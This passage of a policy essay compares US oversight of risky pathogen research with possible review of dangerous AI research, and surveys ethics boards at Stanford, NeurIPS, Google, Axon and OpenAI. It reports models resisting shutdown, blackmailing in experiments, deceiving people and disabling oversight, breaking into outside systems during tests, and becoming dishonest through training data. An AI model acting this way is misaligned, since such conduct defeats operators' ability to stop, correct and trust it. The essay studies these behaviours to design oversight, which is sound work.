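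Biosecurity experts have complained about this gap for years. When the 2024 policy came out, a group of them urged Congress to extend it to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever paid for it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA have the same weakness, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

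A review requirement attached to federal grants would exempt more AI research than it covered. It would apply to university groups, which mostly run smaller experiments, but would miss the companies with the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google pay for their own research, and models from all four broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

The policy also exempts purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation on a government list of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when somebody proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet. A test of whether a chatbot resists shutdown is not life-science research, so neither the policy nor the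 exemption applies to it.

### Whether the reviews have worked

GAO's review has the best figures on what these committees do. Between 2018 and July 2025, NIH referred four projects for the extra review by its parent department. Three went ahead after the researchers changed or removed parts of them, and the fourth got no funding. In two cases the reviewers recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, but agreed that no safer method could answer the question. This is modest evidence that expert reviewers can improve an experiment without stopping it.

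Four projects is very few compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving agents on the dual-use list that NIH supported each year for most of the same period. The two figures come from different policies, so most of those projects would never have qualified for the extra review. Still, the small number could mean that extremely dangerous projects are rare, that researchers avoid proposing them, or that earlier screening misses them. The count also leaves out some of the system's effect, because an NIH committee lets applicants drop the risky part of a project before referral, and projects changed at that stage aren't counted.

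In the publications it reviewed, GAO found no outbreak or illness that had definitely come from this research. One of the eight experts it interviewed believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. Even if both are wrong, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that a system meant to prevent very rare disasters works.

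There is also some evidence of careless review. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how, in 2016, members of an NIH committee discussed whether a proposal for coronavirus research needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it pass without further checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and its account is hostile to NIH. But the failure it describes is ordinary and resembles what happened at Anthropic, where everyone assumed that the test environment had no internet access.

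Applying the rules is difficult even for people who support them. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop about the 2024 policy with 45 safety officers, compliance staff and scientists. The participants approved of the policy's aims but found the text unclear. One said people "literally don't know how to apply this", and participants expected two universities to interpret the same rule differently. Attendance was by invitation. The workshop took place before the policy was due to take effect, so participants were mostly predicting problems rather than describing ones they had experienced. The paper also cites earlier research showing that high-status scientists often resist safety requirements, which an AI company with star researchers might want to bear in mind.

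### The dispute over the new policy

Many scientists think the 2026 policy increased the uncertainty. Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 version, told Reardon (2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*) that agencies could implement the new one in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

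The pause supports their concern. NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article. Experts do not usually consider tuberculosis likely to cause a dangerous epidemic. Some of the other projects studied the antibodies people make against pathogens and did not use the pathogens directly.

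A dispute inside NIH shows how this can happen. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, instructed them to submit the full list for suspension. NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate because the final decision belonged to a later stage, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH may have read the order correctly, but the later stage still does not exist, so projects that the institute's experts considered safe may have been waiting for more than a year.

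The government's best argument for the new policy is that it would make review more independent. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to assess their own projects. An agency that has chosen a project has some interest in finding it safe. Independent review also answers Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, who asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another committee would fill.

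The national body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and it only makes recommendations. Others have proposed stronger bodies. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) favour a separate authority in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress that has not become law, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

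*Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026), published in *Research Ethics*, reports that scholars agree everyone involved in such research has ethical responsibilities. That is true, but it barely narrows down who should be able to stop an experiment.

Reviewers also have to weigh benefits that experts dispute. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. AI researchers can sometimes show a benefit much sooner. Within a year of publishing its blackmail experiment, Anthropic had used the test to reduce blackmail.

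GAO complained that agencies already tell other parts of the government how many risky projects they support and what precautions they require, but keep much of this from the public. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell a careful committee from one that approves everything. The new national body is supposed to publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

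Biology's move from listing dangerous agents to judging possible outcomes suits AI well. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, recommend the same move for AI models trained on biological data. They argue that a list of pathogens gives clear boundaries but misses new dangers and can create a false sense of security. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same problems and would need updating every few months. Reviewers would do better to ask whether an experiment could make a system harder to shut down or better at hiding what it does.

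Biologists and AI researchers also both get results they did not expect. Gronvall points out that scientists cannot always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. Betley and colleagues did not set out to make a malicious model when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and they would honestly have said so on a review form. Approval before an experiment starts is therefore not enough in either field. OpenAI's hacking test suggests that the duty to stop and report within 24 hours may be more valuable than the original form.

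### Where it breaks down

A laboratory can lock up, count and destroy its vials of a pathogen. The US government also tracks who holds the most dangerous pathogens by requiring laboratories to register before they possess, use or transfer them. By contrast, once an AI model or training dataset is published, as Ye and colleagues' datasets were, anyone can copy the files and nobody can find all the copies.

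The difference is one of degree. A virus copies itself without help, whereas a model needs a computer and usually a person to start it. Biology also has copyable files, since scientists can resurrect an extinct pathogen from its genome, as Zimmer and Mueller note. But using a genome sequence still takes synthetic DNA, a laboratory and considerable skill, and the company selling the DNA can check the order, whereas running a downloaded model takes only suitable hardware. Reviewers of AI research should therefore worry more than biology reviewers do about what researchers release, and relatively less about who may do the experiment.

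Measurement is a deeper problem, because researchers need a baseline to say that an experiment has enhanced a trait. A virologist can compare a modified virus with the original in the same kind of animal, such as ferrets, which are an imperfect substitute for people but allow a fairly stable comparison. In Palisade's shutdown tests, however, Grok 4's resistance depended heavily on the wording of one instruction, so it is unclear which figure a form should record.

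There is also no fixed baseline for self-preservation, which rose sharply from one OpenAI model to the next on the test by Migliarini and colleagues. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended the increase. A rule covering every increase in self-preservation would apply to ordinary product updates, while a rule covering only increases that researchers intended would not have covered this one. Biology's seven outcomes are already hard to apply to bacteria, and they would be harder to apply to AI models, whose behaviour can change with the phrasing of a question.

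The stakes are also higher in biology, where researchers accept a national committee and a 90-day wait because the worst outcome is a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues want reviewers of biological AI to concentrate on harms of that size and to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". Nearly all the experiments on self-preservation and simulated conflict could do far less harm. A three-month review of a multiple-choice test would protect nobody, and the developer might have replaced the model before the review ended.

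For AI research, the biosafety levels are more worth copying than the national body. They match the precautions to what could escape, and a local committee can apply them quickly. A model that only answers written questions would need almost no containment. An agent with hacking tools and reduced safeguards would need a tested, sealed network and a person watching who can stop the agent.

The reporting rule for the biosafety levels would also be useful, because at levels 3 and 4 labs must report possible exposures whether or not anyone falls ill. Under a similar rule, Google would have had to report its model's break-ins as soon as it learned of them, even if they had done no harm.

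## Conceptual analysis: which AI research would count

A review requirement has to define which studies it covers, and there are at least four ways to do this. A *purpose rule* covers a study if the researchers set out to create or strengthen a dangerous trait. A *topic rule* covers every study of self-preservation, simulated conflict or autonomous ethical judgement. An *outcome rule* covers any study that could produce a result on a list, such as the seven outcomes listed in US biology policy. A *capability rule* covers a study if the finished system could do serious harm, whatever the researchers built it for.

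AI research has no agreed list of outcomes that would bring a study under oversight. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) contains an early list of dangerous capabilities, which it describes as incomplete. Three outcomes are enough to compare the rules: a study could make a system harder for its operators to stop or correct, better at hiding what it does, or better at threatening or attacking people.

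### Six cases under four rules

The last column of the table gives a common-sense answer to compare with the rules.

| Case | Purpose rule | Topic rule | Outcome rule | Capability rule | Worth reviewing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an unmodified model with a shutdown scenario | No | Yes | No | Only with live tools | Only with live tools |
| Training a model to resist shutdown in order to test detectors | Depends which aim counts | Yes | Yes | Only if the model is powerful | Yes, mainly before release |
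| A game agent rewarded for staying alive | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A robot that keeps itself charged | No | Yes | No | Only if it could hurt someone | Rarely |
| A model trained to win crisis games | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the model is powerful | Usually |
| A commercial model trained to refuse unethical orders | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes | On one point: does it also refuse to stop? |

The topic rule is the easiest to apply, because an administrator would need only a study's title, but it covers all six cases. Suppose a program learns to play Pac-Man and earns a point for every second its character survives. It becomes very good at dodging ghosts, but it still closes when somebody closes the window. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low also acts to avoid losing power. A committee that had to review studies of such systems would soon stop reading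 carefully. The topic rule also misses risky work, since neither the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues nor the hacking tests of 2026 were about self-preservation or machine ethics.

The purpose rule excludes most of the harmless cases, but whether it covers the detector study depends on which aim counts. The researcher wants a model that resists shutdown so that other people can learn to spot such models. The rule covers the study if the immediate aim counts. Judging by the final aim would exempt it, along with nearly every other study in this field, because nearly all the researchers have a defensive final aim.

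Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, give two further reasons for not classifying research by its purpose. Researchers may misdescribe their aims, and even accurately stated aims may not predict what the work leads to. A program that builds false trust with players in a game may have the same design and training as one that does so with fraud victims. Starace and colleagues prefer to classify research by what it could enable, as biologists assign a biosafety level according to what a pathogen can do to its host.

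This is a good argument against using a study's purpose to decide whether to review it. Purpose still matters during the review, because a committee cannot weigh benefits against risks without knowing what the researchers hope to learn.

### What a listed outcome would have to say

The outcome rule matches the common-sense answers best. It excludes the Pac-Man program and the vacuum cleaner and includes the model trained to win crisis games, which might learn to bluff and threaten even though its makers only wanted a strong player. The rule's main fault is that it depends on what a study changes, so it would not require review in the first case, where an unmodified agent has live tools and weakened safeguards.

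The wording of each outcome also matters, because researchers define even a trait like "harder to shut down" in different ways. Thorstad recounts that Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for systems that accept being turned off, do not deceive their programmers, and repair their own safety measures when these break. Elliott Thornley's narrower definition from 2024 requires an agent to shut down when somebody presses the shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to ask for a shutdown. An agent that requests its own shutdown can therefore meet Thorstad's definition but not Thornley's.

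Thorstad also ties the definition to particular circumstances, since resisting shutdown may not be undesirable in every task. For example, a program that controls a hospital ventilator may be right to ignore an off switch pressed by a visitor. Palisade's maths test shows the same difficulty in a milder form. A model counted as resisting if it answered more problems after the warning, but it had been told to solve the problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do worse than interrupt them. A usable outcome would have to specify who gives the order, whether the order is clear, and whether obeying it would hurt anyone.

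The commercial model in the table also needs a precise description. Training a model to refuse to help with fraud makes it safer, but a model that has learned to refuse unethical orders may judge that its own retraining is unethical and refuse that too. Anthropic tries to prevent this in its constitution for Claude by ranking human oversight above the model's other ethical views. Reviewers could give the model a legitimate order to stop in the middle of something it considers important and see what it does, without having to examine all of its ethics.

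### What the finished system could do

The capability rule corrects the outcome rule's main fault by covering unmodified agents that have dangerous tools, but it also covers nearly all work with the best models. A leading commercial model could do serious harm, so a study that used one to summarise court judgements would need review unless the rule also depended on how the researchers had set the model up.

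The set-up can also change after approval. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes three ways a system can become more capable without any change to the underlying model. Its users can give it more computing time for each answer, surround it with better software, or connect it to restricted assets such as biological data or military hardware. A model that has learned to win crisis games can do little damage while it only writes text in a simulation, but it poses a different risk once it has access to military hardware, even without retraining. If a committee approves the model without specifying the set-up, its approval also covers uses it has not reviewed.

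The opposite error occurs with small models. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which on its own could hardly hurt anyone. A capability rule would therefore exempt the search, even though many of the datasets had the same effects in other models. The concern was the training data, which outlasts the model it was tested on. Starace and colleagues avoid this error by asking what the *research* could enable, counting its methods and data as well as the finished system.

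### Traits nobody planned

All four rules work poorly for unintended traits. In a recent example mentioned by Ye and colleagues, a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the deployed model more dishonest. Nobody intended this, and teaching business skills is not a sensitive topic. A purpose rule would have required review only once somebody decided to study the dishonesty, when customers were already using the model.

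An outcome rule would have worked only if a reviewer had foreseen the effect. Ye and colleagues say that nothing marks such data as risky and that there are too many possible side effects to check. In another of their examples, training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it lived in the 19th century. The machine-learning researchers in their experiment barely beat chance, and a review committee's task would be harder because it would have to think of the side effect before judging whether it was likely. A capability rule would have covered Opus 4.7, but also every other training run of a leading model, and it would have given reviewers no reason to look at the business data.

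Several groups have warned that AI systems can develop dangerous abilities or behaviour that nobody intended. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* says that developers could produce models skilled in deception or hacking "without actively seeking these capabilities". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people often discover unexpected tendencies only after a system is in use. Starace and colleagues conclude that a framework limited to systems deliberately built to deceive would miss this risk entirely. They cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which five leading models deceived people or disabled oversight, although nobody had trained them to. The experiments used staged scenarios, so they are better evidence that unplanned deception can happen than of how often it does.

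*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by a team at Anthropic, describes a scale of ways in which a model can come to misbehave. At one end, researchers train or instruct the model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. Next, the behaviour appears in a training set-up that makes it likely, and then in ordinary training. At the far end, it appears even though the developers designed the training to prevent it. Results at that end are the most informative about the products people will use. A rule that defines covered research by its purpose would include the deliberate demonstrations, which are usually the least surprising, but exempt ordinary training runs that might produce the behaviour by accident.

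The U.S. Government's biology policy offers a partial answer. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. "Seeks" refers to the researchers' purpose and "substantial risk" requires a forecast, but "achieves" applies whatever the researchers intended or expected. An AI rule could copy this wording.

However, the word "achieves" only helps if somebody tests for the result. Biologists growing bacteria alongside an antibiotic will test for resistance because they are studying it. A team that trains a model on business skills has no such reason to test whether it has become dishonest or harder to shut down. Most teams will not find an unplanned trait unless a rule requires them to run tests unrelated to their project.

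### Whether "AI gain-of-function" is a coherent category

Some people would define the research that counts by borrowing the term "gain-of-function research" from biology. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to work in which researchers intentionally train a system to be harmful or dangerous so that they can understand it. The paper warns that the resulting capabilities could be much worse than expected, and says that such work may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and careful information sharing.

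At least one real study closely fits this description. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can now download, to be as dangerous as they could make it before OpenAI released it. They gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately trained it to solve hacking exercises. The retrained versions were still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. This finding helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. The method resembles virology research in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in the laboratory to learn how dangerous it could become outside. Testing before release was useful because nobody can recall a downloadable model afterwards.

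*Model Organisms of Misalignment* also accepts part of the comparison. It admits that the research would create models more dangerous than would otherwise exist, but considers this safe because the models of the day were too weak to cause real harm. The best of them still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and operate independently. The team also planned only to retrain existing models, and saw little risk as long as nobody released the results. The paper recommends starting early, while models are weak, and reconsidering the dangers as the work progresses.

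Those were good reasons when GPT-4 was among the best models. They are weaker in 2026, when models have broken into other companies' computers during tests and researchers routinely publish the data for making model organisms. An experiment that needed no special review then may need it now.

Others make the comparison because they see a double standard. Roberts, in *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, a student project by someone with a background in bioethics, noticed that red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) closely resembles gain-of-function research, yet governments tightly regulate gain-of-function research and encourage red teaming. The virologist Angela Rasmussen made the point more sharply after the summer's incidents, retelling them in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) as a story about rival virus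 laboratories whose creations keep escaping while nobody outside steps in. Rasmussen noted that virologists answer to regulators at several levels of government.

The double standard is real, but it mainly concerns containment. In the hacking tests, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse but had not given them new skills. A rule requiring sealed test environments would have applied to these tests whether or not anyone called them gain-of-function research.

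The main argument against the category is that nobody can say which functions count. The online forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* proposes counting any ability that nobody in their right mind would want an AI system to have. Its author concedes that this is a spectrum, and that whether self-improving AI counts depends on how dangerous a person already thinks AI is. One commenter replies that biologists mean a few specific functions, such as transmissibility, and that AI researchers would have to name theirs. Another says that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter.

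The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* calls the term "gain of function" imprecise even in biology and says it came out of policy debates rather than science. The term is harder to apply to AI, because biologists can usually treat a more dangerous pathogen as an exception, whereas AI companies exist to make more capable systems and every new model gains functions.

The term also does not distinguish capability from propensity. Wallace and colleagues increased what a model could do. A researcher who trains a model to resist shutdown mostly changes what it tends to do, using skills it already had. The two kinds of change need different precautions, because a model that is better at hacking is dangerous in the hands of anyone who gives it instructions, while a model that argues against being switched off is mainly a problem for whoever runs it.

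Preventing the AI research would also achieve less than preventing the creation of a new flu strain in a laboratory. The strain might never have arisen in nature, so refusing the experiment could prevent it from ever existing, whereas resistance to shutdown already occurs in models that nobody trained to resist.

"AI gain-of-function" is therefore a fair description of experiments like the one on gpt-oss, in which researchers deliberately increase a dangerous capability and measure it against other models, but a poor one for the rest of the research on self-preservation, simulated conflict and machine ethics. The term also invites argument about the origin of COVID-19. In *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, spends much of the article on Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's leading infectious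 disease official. Borelli argues that companies should have to report serious AI incidents and that the government should not ban the work. Both proposals are sensible without the analogy.

### How many false alarms a screen would raise

Whichever rule applies, someone has to find the studies it covers. With thousands of AI papers a year, the obvious approach is an automatic screen that flags suspicious ones for experts. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10,000 papers are of concern, and that the screen catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900.

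| | Truly of concern | Not of concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 flags, about 9%, are correct. Although the screen is quite accurate, harmless papers are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If only 10 papers in 10,000 were of concern, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. At one hour per paper, one expert would need about 27 working weeks to check the 1,085 flags.

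The same screen is very reliable when it clears a paper, since only about one in 1,800 unflagged papers is of concern. It would therefore be reasonable to use it to decide what experts read, but not to let a flag alone stop or delay a study. Fewer false alarms would help more than a higher catch rate. If the screen wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers instead of 10%, about half of its flags would be right.

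In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) screened 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post their work before journals review it. They first searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The screen flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion, including 114 for signs of dual-use research of concern.

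Nobody knows how many of the 232 flags were correct, because experts did not check them on any large scale. Sharma and colleagues tested the screen on 500 random papers that the keyword search had rejected, and those scored close to zero. This shows that the model can distinguish papers on dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects, but not that it can distinguish a dangerous study of bird flu from a harmless one. Most of the false alarms would come from confusing those two.

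There are signs that it has difficulty with this. The instructions to the model include a worked example, a study that compared how three strains of bird flu spread among hamsters. The example gives the study 3 out of 5 for deliberate enhancement, enough for a flag, on the grounds that comparing the strains "implies adaptation potential". The study's title describes only a comparison of strains from humans, cattle and mountain lions. Repeated runs also disagreed at times. Agreement on the 17 criteria ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A second model gave the same group of papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1.

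Sharma and colleagues do not argue that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were careless. They suggest, among other things, that local safety committees use such a screen to choose which proposals experts look at first, a use that suits the screen's strengths.

AI research would be harder to screen by keyword. Biologists have standard names for pathogens, so a keyword search can discard 95% of papers before the resource-intensive step. A search for "shutdown" would return papers on power stations and operating systems but miss a plan to train GPT-4o on insecure code. Another limitation is that Sharma and colleagues screen finished papers, which is too late to prevent an accident during the work. Screening earlier would require access to research plans, which AI companies do not publish.

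### What a usable definition would need

A better trigger for review would be a few facts that someone outside the team can check before the study starts: whether the researchers will train a model towards a listed trait, whether the system can damage anything or anyone outside the test, whether they have turned off its usual safeguards, and whether they will release the model or its training data. A reviewer can check these against the training plan, network settings and release plan without judging anybody's motives. The detector study would need review, as would a shutdown test on an unmodified agent with live tools, but the Pac-Man program and the vacuum cleaner would not.

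These questions would not have identified the data that made Opus 4.7 dishonest, so the definition also needs a duty to stop and report when a trait appears. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack. He faulted OpenAI for relying on an assessment from the start of the test, because a long task can create new risks as it goes on. Each change should prompt a reassessment of the model's abilities and tools and a new decision on whether to continue.

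For training, that could mean running the same short set of tests before, during and after, with identical wording because small changes to it alter the results so much. If a dangerous trait rose past a set level, the team would have to pause and tell someone outside it. Starace and colleagues similarly propose that high-risk experiments on deception end automatically if they cross limits fixed in advance.

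The limit on misaligned answers would affect which training runs could continue. Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on insecure code and asked it 48 preselected questions, and 6% of its answers were misaligned. A 5% limit would have stopped that training run, but a 10% limit would not. Someone who does not need the model to pass should therefore set the limit before training starts.

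## The record of AI ethics boards and research reviews

Universities, conferences and companies have all tried reviewing AI work on ethical grounds. Their reviewers have mostly given advice, rarely turned anything down, and almost never had the final say. They have spent most of their time on biased data, privacy and consent, and reviewing those issues takes different skills from checking whether an agent can escape a test environment.

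### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, is the best-documented attempt to review AI research before it starts. Its founders wanted to cover harms to society, which an IRB has to leave out. They took some inspiration from a Microsoft programme that had considered effects on whole communities since 2013. They had no legal power over anyone, so Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

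Applicants send HAI a short statement with their proposal. The statement describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and then the design decisions that will reduce those risks. The founders made the account of design decisions compulsory because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and forwards only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, and the whole panel discusses the most worrying ones. The panel can pass a proposal with comments, ask the researchers for a response or, as a last resort, recommend that HAI not fund it. HAI makes the final decision. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

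In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, but eventually supported all 41.

The researchers liked the process. Of the 35 lead researchers on small grants, 23 answered a survey. All 23 would submit to the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, although six others had barely started and expected to make some. One team, which was studying well-being in buildings, considered making privacy its main research question. Another researcher couldn't act on the panel's comments about data collection because the data had already been collected. Some researchers had applied partly because of the ethics review, so the survey results probably make the process look better than it is.

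One small project shows how little could satisfy the panel. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work, which an employer might use to spy on staff. In their statement, they said they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features, and the researchers' reply covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody sold the device. The team eventually promised to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper it published. The panel accepted this, although an employer could buy and use the sensor without reading the papers.

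A later case is more encouraging. Researchers planning a program to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. After the panel pressed them to do more, they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then began developing guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

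Stanford HAI (2024) describes this case and reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the HAI projects. The panel tells the funder when it thinks a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, but Stanford HAI does not say how often that has happened.

The review is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page statement from every applicant. But like the biology policy, the review has no authority over a company that funds its own experiments.

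### NeurIPS and its ethics flags

The AI conference NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020. Ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for ethics reviewers to comment on. Under the conference's handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but the program chairs, who run the selection, may do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, a rule that could affect some work on simulated conflict.

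Ethics reviews have very rarely led to rejection. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight were eventually included. They rejected another because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. One paper in a separate track for datasets was also rejected, partly on ethical grounds.

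*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2022 the ethics chairs considered the problems with four dataset papers serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. In 2023, NeurIPS counted 502 flagged papers, or 3.77% of submissions.

Ethics flags seem to change papers more than they change the research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, a similar conference that publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews. They found 446 papers that had received an ethics flag, been rejected or withdrawn, and later reappeared in public, and compared the submitted version of each with the later one.

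| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The substantive changes included removing information that identified people and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

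The 83% of papers without a substantive change is less damning than it looks, because some of the flags were probably mistaken. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2021, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time. If ICLR's flags are similar, many authors had nothing to fix. The comparison also omits any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag.

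Still, conference review often comes months after an experiment has ended, too late to prevent an accident during it. After running an ethics review for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, the program chairs recommended doing as much of the review as possible before submission and said that a conference committee is not the best group to do it (*Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*). Even harm from publication is hard to prevent at this stage, since NeurIPS allows authors to post their papers online before review. A company's routine safety test, such as OpenAI's hacking exercise, may never become a conference paper.

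Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors submit their plans for ethics review early, as a condition of submitting the full paper. That would help with academic work if the researchers already knew where they hoped to publish.

### Boards at Google, Axon and OpenAI

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. The council's role was only advisory, so it could not have stopped a project. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

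The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some effect. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In May 2022 its members voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project.

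The Axon board voted against the drones but had no power to stop them. Axon paused the project only amid a public row and resignations from the board. A board can use resignations this way about once, because the members who resign are no longer there to review the next project.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was still operating in 2026. It examines evidence about how dangerous a model is and advises management on whether the safeguards are good enough. Management decides, and a committee of the board can delay a release. The group reviewed the deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss that Wallace and colleagues trained, and agreed that the model had not reached "High" risk. This review concerned the model's release. OpenAI has not said that the group approved the risky training beforehand or named any research project that the group stopped.

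| Body | Who sits on it | When it reviews | Who can stop a project | Known refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Mostly faculty | Before funding | The funder | None in the first year |
| NeurIPS | Volunteer ethics reviewers | After the research | Program chairs | One main-track paper in 2021 |
| Google's council | Eight outsiders | Never met | Google | None |
| Axon's board | Outside experts | Before a product trial | Axon | Two adverse recommendations, one followed |
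| OpenAI's group | Senior staff | Mainly before release | Management; a board committee can delay a release | None made public |

### Choices in designing a board

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), Sara Jordan, then a professor of public administration at Virginia Tech, set out a fairly complete design for a board. Jordan took the biosafety committee as the best model and asked for at least seven members, including experts in designing and programming AI and at least one person from outside the institution. As AI systems become more capable, another member would represent their interests, much as vets do for the animals on committees that review animal research.

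Jordan's emphasis on technical expertise seems right. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examined how research ethics committees at universities and companies deal with AI. Digital Government Hub's summary lists a lack of expertise among the six main problems the report found. Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* notes that the committees had also approved some AI research that later caused controversy, including work on facial recognition. A panel of philosophers, doctors and sociologists can ask good questions about a stress sensor, but they would need an engineer to tell them whether a test network was really sealed.

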